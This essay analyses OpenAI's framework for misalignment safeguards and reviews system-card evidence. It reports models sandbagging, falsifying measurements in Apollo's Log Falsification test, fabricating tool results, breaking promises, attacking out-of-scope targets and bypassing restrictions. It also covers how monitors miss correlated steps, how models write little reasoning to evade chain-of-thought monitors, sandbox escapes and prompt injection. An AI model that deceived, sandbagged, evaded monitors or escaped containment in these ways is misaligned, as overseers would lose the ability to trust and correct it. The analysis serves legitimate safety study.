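A model could also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, it suggests either finding a testing method that overcomes it or assuming a conservatively high score. Sandbagging has become a practical concern because when testers told Astra to sandbag, it seemed able to evade monitors built specifically to detect it.

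Of the five claims, this one has probably weakened most. OpenAI still relied on it in its February 2026 argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. By September, it had written that Astra's cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously" meant that the framework required safeguards even for internal use. The claim may still hold for some routes, such as those that need hands-on laboratory work, but it no longer works as a general argument about OpenAI's strongest models.

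### Value Alignment

A model with good values would avoid causing harm even in situations its developers never thought of. OpenAI suggests two kinds of safeguard to support this claim. One is training the model to extend its learned values to new cases. The other is interpretability and steering, or examining the model's internal activity and adjusting it directly, to control deception and scheming.

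The framework proposes two sources of evidence. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, would create environments and adversarial requests that probe the limits of the model's values. OpenAI would also search user reports, monitoring results and records of past deployments for unexpected failures.

Red-teaming can miss rare misconduct. When Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. More runs solve this problem if the failures are random, but not if the model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. Stein-Perlman raised this objection in 2025, arguing that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would occur during testing.

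OpenAI's recent results show better conduct but give more reason to doubt the tests. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

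Apollo was more cautious about its own results. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples included a mention that it might be in a test. Because of this, and because testing lasted three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

There have also been incidents in past deployments. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model couldn't find the information it needed for a test of its citations, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it as its source. This is far from severe harm, but it is the sort of unexpected failure OpenAI's test is meant to detect.

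Even a clean record would be weak evidence of how the next model will behave. As thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier.

### Instruction Alignment

This claim holds only if the model follows its instructions and those instructions exclude the harm. Even a perfectly obedient model could damage other people's servers if nobody had told it to leave them alone.

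OpenAI therefore lists safeguards for both parts. It can train the model to follow instructions and to know which ones take priority when they conflict. It can also write its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to rule out the risky paths. Further training could teach the model to work with users, avoid unnecessary risks and recognize its own uncertainty. OpenAI would test the claim by checking whether the model consistently does what its users asked or wanted, either in large-scale use or in realistic tests. It would count an attempt to escape a container, or a lie to placate a user, as evidence against the claim.

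An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Astra's system card, shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited internet access.

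So a clearer rule reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%. But users and developers rarely anticipate everything, and Astra sometimes broke even the clear rule. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute didn't yet know how much this had influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the experiment is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

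OpenAI's own tests show the largest gains on this claim. In one test, models ran into a restriction during a task, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. In simulated workplaces, the rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases and data leaks, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. These situations were deliberately difficult and mostly low-stakes. Still, a model that disregards a restriction's evident purpose in about a fifth of cases doesn't follow instructions "consistently," as OpenAI's wording of the claim requires.

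### Reliable and Robust System Oversight

Oversight should work even if the model has harmful aims. OpenAI's examples include a monitor that supervises the agent's actions and a requirement that a person approve either every action or only those the monitor flags. People could also review the model's reasoning, if it faithfully reflects why the model acts. OpenAI could record all actions in a database that nobody can edit and have monitors review them afterwards.

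To test a monitor, red-teamers would train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the agent themselves, and measure how much of the harmful behaviour the monitor catches. The system would have to block whatever the monitor flags, or OpenAI would need studies showing that people with the relevant expertise understand the flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. Monitors that review actions after they happen would need time limits, because even a perfect monitor is of little use if its warning arrives after the model's weights have been exfiltrated.

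OpenAI's evaluations suggest that many highly destructive actions are incriminating in themselves, so a monitor could flag them without reading the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor safety research is much harder to detect because it looks like an honest mistake. The chain of thought can help tell the two apart, but Astra includes a smaller amount of incriminating material there than GPT-5.6 Sol does and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning.

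The claim has therefore become stronger for open security breaches but weaker for subtle sabotage, even though OpenAI now monitors more of its systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that in September 2026, monitoring flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the live internet during training.

### What 90% recall means for a whole plan

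A monitor's recall can give a misleading impression of safety because harmful plans usually have several steps. If a monitor has 90% recall, it catches nine in ten harmful steps. For a plan that needs three steps the monitor can see, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if the misses are independent. If the misses are fully correlated, so that whatever hides one step also hides the others, the chance is 10%, which is a hundred times higher at the same recall.

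Partial correlation is nearly as bad. If half of the misses come from a blind spot that hides entire plans and the other half are random, the monitor will miss the whole plan about 5% of the time.

A monitor's misses are likely to be correlated when the model is misaligned. Once the model finds a way of describing its actions that the monitor accepts, it can use the same description at every step. OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor on its chain of thought could lead it to write disproportionately little there, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. A habit like that would affect all three steps.

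Testers should therefore measure how often the monitor misses whole plans. Testing about 30 varied plans would give a 95% chance of exposing a 10% miss rate. Supporting a claim of a 0.1% miss rate with the same confidence would require the monitor to catch about 3,000 plans without a miss, and those plans would have to resemble the ones a misaligned model would choose. That makes OpenAI's idea of training an adversarial agent a good one, because the agent would search for the blind spot instead of finding it by chance.

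Routine sampling could also reveal misses that no red-teamer had thought of. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening for further review, though its most sensitive workloads skip that screening and go straight to the next stage. A second monitor reduces the risk only to the extent that it catches cases that the first misses.

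The risk also depends on when the monitor reviews actions. If it reviews them only after they happen and the third step is the harm itself, it can prevent the harm only by catching one of the first two steps. The risk is then 1% even if the misses are independent.

### System Architecture

OpenAI can also limit the model's access to the internet, tools, credentials and the file system, or prevent it from keeping information between sessions. A model with no outside connection can't send its weights anywhere, even if it tries.

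OpenAI proposes to test these limits by red-teaming them and by running "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break through an easier version of the security controls. If it fails, the real controls will probably hold, and if it succeeds, OpenAI gets a warning before the real ones are in danger. But a failed attempt can't be relied on as evidence if the model held back during the test or if the real system has a flaw that the easier version lacks. In the September incident, the model got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. A canary evaluation could easily have missed this, because it tests a copy of the controls and the fault was in the live setup.

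This claim has become weaker for models with strong cyber capabilities, because they are good at breaking through restrictions. In an expert-led test described by OpenAI, Astra chained exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web file. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to redesign its research networks so that breaking into one workload or service wouldn't by itself give a model unauthorized access to the internet. That should make an escape harder, but a model that can find one unknown flaw may also be able to find the second one it would need to get out.

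An agent that books flights or researches companies has to use the web, so OpenAI can't cut off its access without making it useless. For such products, the architecture can block some routes to harm, but OpenAI has to rely on other claims for the rest.

### Misaligned models and hijacked models

It makes sense for Appendix C.2 to cover hijacked models along with misaligned ones, because screening users wouldn't help in either case. For example, hidden instructions on a web page could lead an agent to use its owner's passwords for an attacker, even though the owner has done nothing wrong.

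The five claims don't hold up equally well in both cases, however.

| Claim | If the model itself has harmful aims | If an attacker hijacks a well-behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of Autonomous Capability | Can hold, if testers found the model's full ability | Weaker, because the attacker can supply the missing plan |
| Value Alignment | False | Holds only if the model's values withstand the manipulation |
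| Instruction Alignment | Unreliable, since the model may obey only while that suits it | Holds only if the model can tell its user's instructions from the attacker's |
| Reliable and Robust System Oversight | Should hold, unless the model evades the monitors | Should hold, unless the attacker knows how to evade them |
| System Architecture | Should hold, unless the model finds a flaw | Should hold, unless the attacker opens a way in from outside |

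Recent models resist hijacking better. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent came across a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples, and Astra never did. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, tried 1,810 selected attacks. An attacker given 15 attempts at each scenario still had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against Sol.

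Two of the misuse claims, robustness and usage monitoring, can provide additional support by limiting how a misaligned model uses "its own or another model's capabilities". If a misaligned agent asks a second model to write part of a cyberattack, the second model may refuse, or a filter designed to catch human criminals may flag the request. If OpenAI has removed dangerous knowledge about viruses from a model, neither a terrorist nor the model itself can use it. Refusal training helps less against the misaligned model itself, because it depends on that model's willingness to refuse. OpenAI doesn't include its third misuse claim, that only trusted users get access, and that claim would do little to restrain the model.

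Mowshowitz is sceptical of both ways of using the appendix. He doubts that OpenAI could convincingly show that a model is aligned. He also thinks it reckless to release a model that is known to undermine its safeguards just because other safeguards seem strong enough to contain it. He accepts containment as one layer of defence but calls it "madness" as the main plan.

OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls alignment the primary lever for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. That order is sensible, but it relies most on claims that testers find hard to verify. Evaluation awareness makes this worse because it can affect several claims at once. A model that recognizes tests could hide its abilities in an autonomy evaluation, behave well in front of red-teamers, and fail a canary evaluation on purpose.

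### The meaning of "sufficiently minimize"

Whichever claims OpenAI uses, the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, said the update had stronger requirements for what this phrase meant in practice. Version 2 makes OpenAI set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it doesn't state those levels. For example, a monitor must have a "high" recall rate, which could mean 80% or 99.9%.

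Stein-Perlman called the standard extremely vague. It requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk, which means only that they must be good enough. That would be the right requirement for any model at any level of danger, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the misalignment claims. He reads them as requiring OpenAI to show, by any argument it likes, that the model wouldn't succeed in causing the harm under the conditions of its release. He found it hard to object to that as a principle, but doubted that the defences would hold.

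OpenAI describes the safeguards and tests in Appendix C as illustrative, not definitive or comprehensive, and acknowledges that many of the techniques "require further research". This is fair for a document written before OpenAI had treated any model as High. But because the list is illustrative, OpenAI could meet the standard without running any of the tests in the table, or run all of them and still fall short.

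OpenAI could commit to standards for individual safeguards, such as a minimum recall for its monitor against an agent trained to evade it, measured over whole plans, or a maximum time between a harmful action and a human response. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI had met its own standards. This is more realistic than setting a precise limit on the overall risk, which might not help much because nobody can calculate the probability that a new kind of model will cause a catastrophe.

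Later documents add detail but do not set such a bar. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, includes "appropriate safety margins" and makes a holistic judgement. It also defines three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it can do sustained, complex work at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. In September, when OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards adequate for a Critical model, it again used the phrase "sufficiently minimize" and gave no number.

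Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants to produce one before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

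Some of the accompanying guidelines would fill gaps in Appendix C.2. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a level at which they would stop. They should also hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade chain-of-thought monitors. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

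## What the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 safeguards reports argued

ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-5 followed three weeks later. Each system card includes a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI makes nearly the same argument in both summaries, that it can stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. Neither summary covers the case where a model causes the harm itself.

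### Why OpenAI treated both models as High

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the agent was a little better. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, every improvement could look too small to matter even as the series crossed the threshold.

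OpenAI measured ChatGPT agent's biological capability with a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses. With web browsing, this version scored highest of the models tested at fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.

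The agent's advantage was in finding scattered information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the agent for OpenAI, chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent. They found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it gave wrong details that could make a semi-experienced attacker waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

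OpenAI gave a different main reason for rating GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. It again lacked definitive evidence and placed the model "on the cusp" of High, but it applied the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. The card's introduction still calls the decision precautionary. The biology results alone gave OpenAI little reason to raise the rating. On a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point above o3, while o3 still scored higher on a test of hands-on knowledge. SecureBio found the helpful-only versions of the two models broadly similar.

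Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, agreed that the agent might have dangerous biological capabilities but thought OpenAI hadn't ruled them out for o3 either. That model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help for a novice. The objection is fair and suggests that the precaution came a few months late. Stein-Perlman also noted that OpenAI had previously argued its models were safe to release because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but that under the new rating it had to rely on its safeguards.

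### Two routes to a biological weapon

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts on a threat model, meaning an account of how severe harm could come about and where its AI could contribute. OpenAI describes two main pathways:

1. A model helps novices to acquire or create a known biological threat and use it.
2. A model directly helps experts to create, modify and use known biological threats.

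The novice pathway matches the framework's High threshold. OpenAI also included the expert pathway, which goes beyond that threshold, because the experts it consulted were concerned about it.

OpenAI then traced how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and listed dozens of techniques. It called a step critical if an attacker who failed at it would lose a lot of time or give up, if several kinds of attacker commonly needed it, and if AI could help a great deal with it. OpenAI used the critical steps to guide its choice of safeguards. It concluded from this analysis that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice.

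In GPT-5's card, OpenAI repeats both pathways and refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for the details.

### Three claims about people

OpenAI answers this threat model with three claims, and it uses the same three for GPT-5:

- Robustness: with the safeguards in place, users can't cause severe harm by either pathway.
- Enforcement: if a model does give dangerous help and the automated protections miss it, OpenAI will detect this and respond before it leads to severe harm.
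- Access control: security measures reduce the chance that a bad actor steals the helpful-only version.

To make its safeguards robust, OpenAI relies on training and a two-stage biology monitor. It trained both models to refuse every request for help with a weapon, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have uses in both medicine and weapons. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, training alone led to a safe response 87.9% of the time for ChatGPT agent and 92.1% for gpt-5-thinking, so OpenAI relies on the monitor for the rest.

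OpenAI scans conversations and bans people who try to make a biological threat, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. It tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. Every red-teamer active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would be effective, because an attacker could use several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this, but it gives no figures in the public summary for how well they work.

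Enforcement was harder for GPT-5 because OpenAI also offered the model through its API, which other companies use to build products. OpenAI may not know who uses those products, so it added a field where developers can give each user a separate identifier. This lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI may revoke a developer's access if dangerous requests continue and the developer won't use the field.

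Robustness and enforcement closely follow two of the framework's misuse claims, but access control fits the third less closely. That claim is that people given access to a model won't misuse it, whereas in these summaries OpenAI argues about theft, which the framework covers under security controls. At the time, OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted life scientists a less restricted model.

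### No pathway for a misaligned model

All three claims are about people, either users or thieves. In the two summaries, OpenAI describes no pathway in which the model itself causes the harm and makes none of the framework's five misalignment claims. For example, it doesn't argue that ChatGPT agent was too limited to carry out an attack alone, or that the agent's restricted permissions would prevent one.

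The closest the reports come to discussing a misaligned model is "agent hijacking", which OpenAI lists with jailbreaks and account takeovers as weaknesses an attacker might exploit. But the attacker is still a person who wants a biological weapon and might hijack an agent to get help with it.

Some of the misuse safeguards would also restrain a misaligned agent. The biology monitor scans the agent's calls to external tools as well as its answers, so it might stop an agent that tried to send a dangerous protocol to a laboratory on its own initiative.

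Enforcement would help much less. OpenAI expects to identify attackers by what they ask for over weeks or months, but the user of a misaligned agent may never ask for anything suspicious. Banning that user would punish an innocent person and leave the same model running for everyone else.

The internal reports may cover more. OpenAI writes that they include details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. It also calls its two pathways the "main" ones, so there may be others. But a general explanation of why the agent couldn't carry out a biological attack by itself would give attackers little help, so secrecy doesn't obviously explain why it was left out.

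### Limits on what ChatGPT agent could do

ChatGPT agent could use websites through a visual browser, run code in a terminal, and read a user's files through connections to services such as Google Drive. In a separate part of the card, on product-specific risks, OpenAI describes how it restricted these powers to guard against harmful requests from users, mistakes by the agent, and prompt injection (the use of hidden instructions to hijack an agent).

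OpenAI presents these measures as product protections and doesn't cite them in its summary of the Safeguards Report, but several of them could support one of the framework's misalignment claims.

| Measure | How it worked at launch | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmations | The agent asked before actions such as buying something or sending an email | Instruction Alignment, and to some extent System Oversight |
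| Watch mode | The agent paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching | System Oversight |
| Terminal network limits | Code in the terminal could download only images, certain datasets and related information | System Architecture |
| Disabled memory | The agent couldn't use ChatGPT's memory of past conversations | System Architecture |
| Training against prompt injection | The agent learned to ignore instructions planted in its path | Instruction Alignment |

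The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, did about as well, with 90.8% for the version based on GPT-4o and 92.1% for the one based on o3. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For the most serious actions, the rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document.

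These results are good for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but the training offers little protection against a misaligned one. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for approval, so the agent has to recognize when an action needs it and then request it. A misaligned agent could act without asking. The framework's example of oversight, by contrast, is a system that forces human approval, which would work without the agent's cooperation.

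Watch mode comes closer to that. When the agent was using the visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, the product paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The pause did not depend on the agent's cooperation. But the user still had to notice and understand a harmful action in time, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often users did.

Of these measures, the terminal limits would be the most effective against a misaligned agent, because they apply whatever the agent is trying to do. But they covered only the terminal, so the agent could still send information through its browser. OpenAI turned off memory so that an injected instruction couldn't extract personal data from it. This would also have made it harder for a misaligned agent to carry a plan from one conversation to the next, though it might have been able to leave notes in the user's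 cloud storage. OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode, the terminal limits and the memory restriction, so any safety argument based on them would need updating whenever it did.

### How well the agent resisted prompt injection

OpenAI used several sets of attacks to test the agent's training against prompt injection. On artificial examples in a text-based browser, the agent ignored the planted instructions 99.5% of the time. It did less well in the visual browser, where OpenAI based its first test on attacks that red-teamers had found.

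| Share of attacks resisted in the visual browser | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Fetching other data and leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The new agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring stray instructions, but worse than the o3 version at protecting data. The last row is the most troubling because the agent had to take several steps for the attacker, finding the sensitive information and then sending it out. It did so in a third of cases, compared with a quarter for Operator with o3. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so some of that gap may be chance.

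These figures are for the model alone. The product also had automated monitors and filters for prompt injection, which should have stopped some of the attacks that got past the model. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got past the released agent's protections about half the time by combining two ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

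OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5. Once the model had read something through a connected service, OpenAI let it open only saved copies of web pages, so that it couldn't leak private data through a live request. This restriction would support what the framework calls System Architecture. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 problems, 10 of them notable. OpenAI fixed some before the release and planned other fixes. It again left this subject out of its summary of the Safeguards Report.

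All these results provide evidence about hijacked models, which Appendix C.2 also covers, but much less about models with harmful aims of their own.

### Made-up tool results

The ChatGPT agent card also describes misconduct that no attacker had prompted. SecureBio asked the agent to generate protein sequences with a biological design tool. According to OpenAI, the agent couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. The o3 model had behaved similarly after failures of this kind.

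In this incident, the agent couldn't complete a technical task that an attacker might need, which gives some support to one of the misalignment claims, Lack of Autonomous Capability. But it also misled its user about what it had done, which counts against two others, Value Alignment and Instruction Alignment.

This single case supports only limited conclusions. SecureBio was using the helpful-only version, which may behave differently from the released product, and its test was still in development. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened or whether the agent's reasoning showed an intention to deceive. The incident is still relevant to whether people can trust the agent's account of its own work. OpenAI reports it among the biology results and draws no conclusion about alignment from it. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to admit when a tool had failed and published the results on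 deception in a separate part of the card.

### The criticism that OpenAI ignored misalignment

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "didn't say anything" about misalignment in the ChatGPT agent card. AI Lab Watch added that OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming but apparently not this one. OpenAI also didn't seem to measure autonomy, though autonomy appeared to be the main capability that would trigger misalignment safeguards. Stein-Perlman considers misalignment and stolen model weights more dangerous than misuse through an API, so on that view OpenAI had put most of its effort into the smaller problem. But the overall assessment was that OpenAI's work was on a similar level to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and above every other AI company's.

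The best reply is that the framework didn't require misalignment safeguards for a High rating in biology. Stein-Perlman had already read it this way in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The later criticism is therefore best understood as a complaint about OpenAI's priorities and planning, not an accusation that the company broke its rules.

The reply is a strong defence against a charge of non-compliance, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the subject out. OpenAI had already gone beyond the High threshold by adding the pathway for experts, so it clearly didn't treat the threshold as a limit on what its threat model could cover.

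OpenAI also had some of the evidence it needed to argue that the agent was unlikely to carry out a biological attack on its own, and it could have made a preliminary case in a paragraph. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the agent failed to complete either of two simulated network attacks, even when testers gave it a rough plan. When OpenAI later repeated the easier one with more attempts, the agent succeeded without help in one of 30. The biology experts who tried the agent also found it weaker at tasks that required it to act, such as using design tools, than at tasks that required knowledge.

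Such a paragraph would not have replaced a proper test of Long-range Autonomy, the ability that could have prompted a separate misalignment report. OpenAI published no direct test of that ability for ChatGPT agent. For GPT-5, it published outside evaluations of autonomy and deception but didn't use them in the argument of its safeguards summary.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had since introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safeguards summary that covered only malicious users would be hard to reconcile with that process.

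## Evidence about GPT-5's own conduct

OpenAI left misalignment out of GPT-5's safeguards summary but published a good deal of evidence about it elsewhere in the same system card. The general safety results include OpenAI's own tests of deception, and an update on sandbagging includes tests by Apollo Research. The chapter on self-improvement includes an evaluation of autonomy by METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Most of this evidence compares GPT-5's reasoning model with o3.

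### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI calls a model deceptive when its answer to the user misrepresents its reasoning or its actions. A model can learn to deceive from deceptive text in its training data. It can also learn this during reinforcement learning, because a grader that is easy to fool will reward a confident false answer. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't.

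For GPT-5, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. It used three settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as a lack of network access or a job too large to finish;
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors;
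- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that the user hadn't attached.

OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with o3 on four tests. One of them, AbstentionBench, contains questions that a model should decline to answer because they are ambiguous, badly posed or unanswerable.

| Test | What OpenAI measured | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Deceptive responses | 17% | 47% |
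| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about missing images | Deceptive responses | 9% | 87% |
| AbstentionBench | Questions the model rightly declined to answer | 53% | 44% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training, GPT-5's deception rate was 64% to 90% lower than o3's. The improvement on AbstentionBench was much smaller. GPT-5 tried to answer 47% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 56% for o3. This may mean the training carried over only partly to unfamiliar situations. But AbstentionBench also tests whether a model can tell that a question has no answer, so a perfectly honest model could do badly on it.

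These results could support two of the framework's misalignment claims, Instruction Alignment and Value Alignment. When OpenAI tested Astra a year later, it said this kind of deception was serious because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because the habit may indicate that the model generally puts finishing a task ahead of safety. For example, a research agent that reported a pass on a safety test it couldn't run could mislead a laboratory about the next model, even if the agent had no harmful aim.

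GPT-5 was clearly more honest than o3, and it was less deceptive for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tests. But it still deceived the user in about one in six difficult coding tasks, and that is hard to reconcile with Value Alignment, which allows very few signs of deception. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause problems, though, and its monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in a sample representative of ordinary use.

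### Apollo's tests of covert action

OpenAI's deception tests mostly involve tasks the model can't complete. Apollo tested for deception in situations where the model could complete the task but had a reason to mislead someone. Its 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments and over 4,600 samples. GPT-5 acted covertly or deceptively in about 4% of runs, o3 in 8%, and the helpful-only version of GPT-5 in 28%.

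Apollo could read GPT-5's internal reasoning during these tests and found deceptive reasoning before the covert actions, so the actions are unlikely to have been just mistakes. But Apollo designed the situations to elicit deception, so the rates don't measure how often GPT-5 deceives people in ordinary use.

After the release, Apollo Research published more detail in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 sometimes broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. It also sometimes underperformed on purpose so that testers wouldn't remove capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Such sandbagging could undermine any safety argument that relies on low test scores.

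The clearest example is a test called Log Falsification, in which the model takes measurements for an organization and reports them to an auditor. The model has information that accurate figures could lead regulators to shut the organization down. One version of the instructions gives the model a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service. The other adds that this is its only goal and sole measure of success.

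| Share of runs | o3 | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal: reported a false value | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Ordinary goal: stood by it during an audit | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong goal: reported a false value | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Strong goal: stood by it during an audit | 1% | 18% | 99% |

Wording the goal more strongly made GPT-5 about six times as likely to falsify a measurement. In its reasoning, GPT-5 typically treated the strong goal as overriding its usual policy of honesty. With the ordinary goal, its justifications were more convoluted. Once, when it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a "backup refrigerator" and made up a reading for it.

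This is a problem for Value Alignment, because a model with good values should keep to them even when given a forceful instruction. It also shows a limit of Instruction Alignment, since GPT-5 was in one sense following its instructions when it lied for an organization that had told it nothing else mattered. Businesses could easily write such instructions without intending to encourage fraud, so OpenAI would need to show that its own higher-priority rules still prevented serious harm.

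GPT-5 also did worse than o3 on Log Falsification, even though its overall rate of covert action was about half of o3's. An average over many environments can hide a weakness in the one that matters. If severe harm would come from an agent falsifying safety data, a safeguards report should give more weight to that test than to the overall average.

The results for the helpful-only version of GPT-5 suggest that the model's honesty depends heavily on training that this version lacks. A version that readily falsifies measurements might also misrepresent its abilities in OpenAI's capability tests. Anyone who stole it would also have a more deceptive agent.

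### Apollo's correction

In the system card, Apollo reported that in runs where GPT-5 acted covertly, it less often showed awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo saw this as some evidence that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but later withdrew that interpretation.

For the new analysis, Apollo Research improved the instructions for the model that graded the reasoning and distinguished two kinds of awareness. "Grader awareness" means reasoning about the environment's purpose and what behaviour it rewards. The narrower "alignment evaluation awareness" means recognizing a test of honesty, ethics or alignment. Apollo also adopted a stricter definition of covert action in one environment, an impossible coding task, and GPT-5's rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. Averaged over 24 environments, the revised rates of covert action were 2.46% for GPT-5, 5.12% for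 o3 and 28.36% for the helpful-only version.

The link between awareness and honesty was still there when Apollo pooled all its samples, but it was very weak (a correlation of −0.051) and came from differences between environments. As a hypothetical example, suppose Apollo runs 100 samples of an obvious ethics test and 100 of a coding task. The model voices awareness in 50 of the ethics samples and 10 of the coding samples. It deceives in 2% of the ethics samples and 20% of the coding samples, whether or not it voices awareness. In the pooled data, the model deceives in 5% of the aware samples and about 14% of the others, even though awareness makes no difference in either environment.

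Within most of the real environments, Apollo found no significant relationship between GPT-5 recognizing an alignment test and acting covertly. The exception was a test of covert rule-breaking, which had the opposite pattern, as GPT-5 acted covertly more often in samples where it recognized an alignment test. Apollo noted that in that environment the model tended to reason more deeply about the ethical conflict when it went on to break the rule, which would also give it more chances to mention the test.

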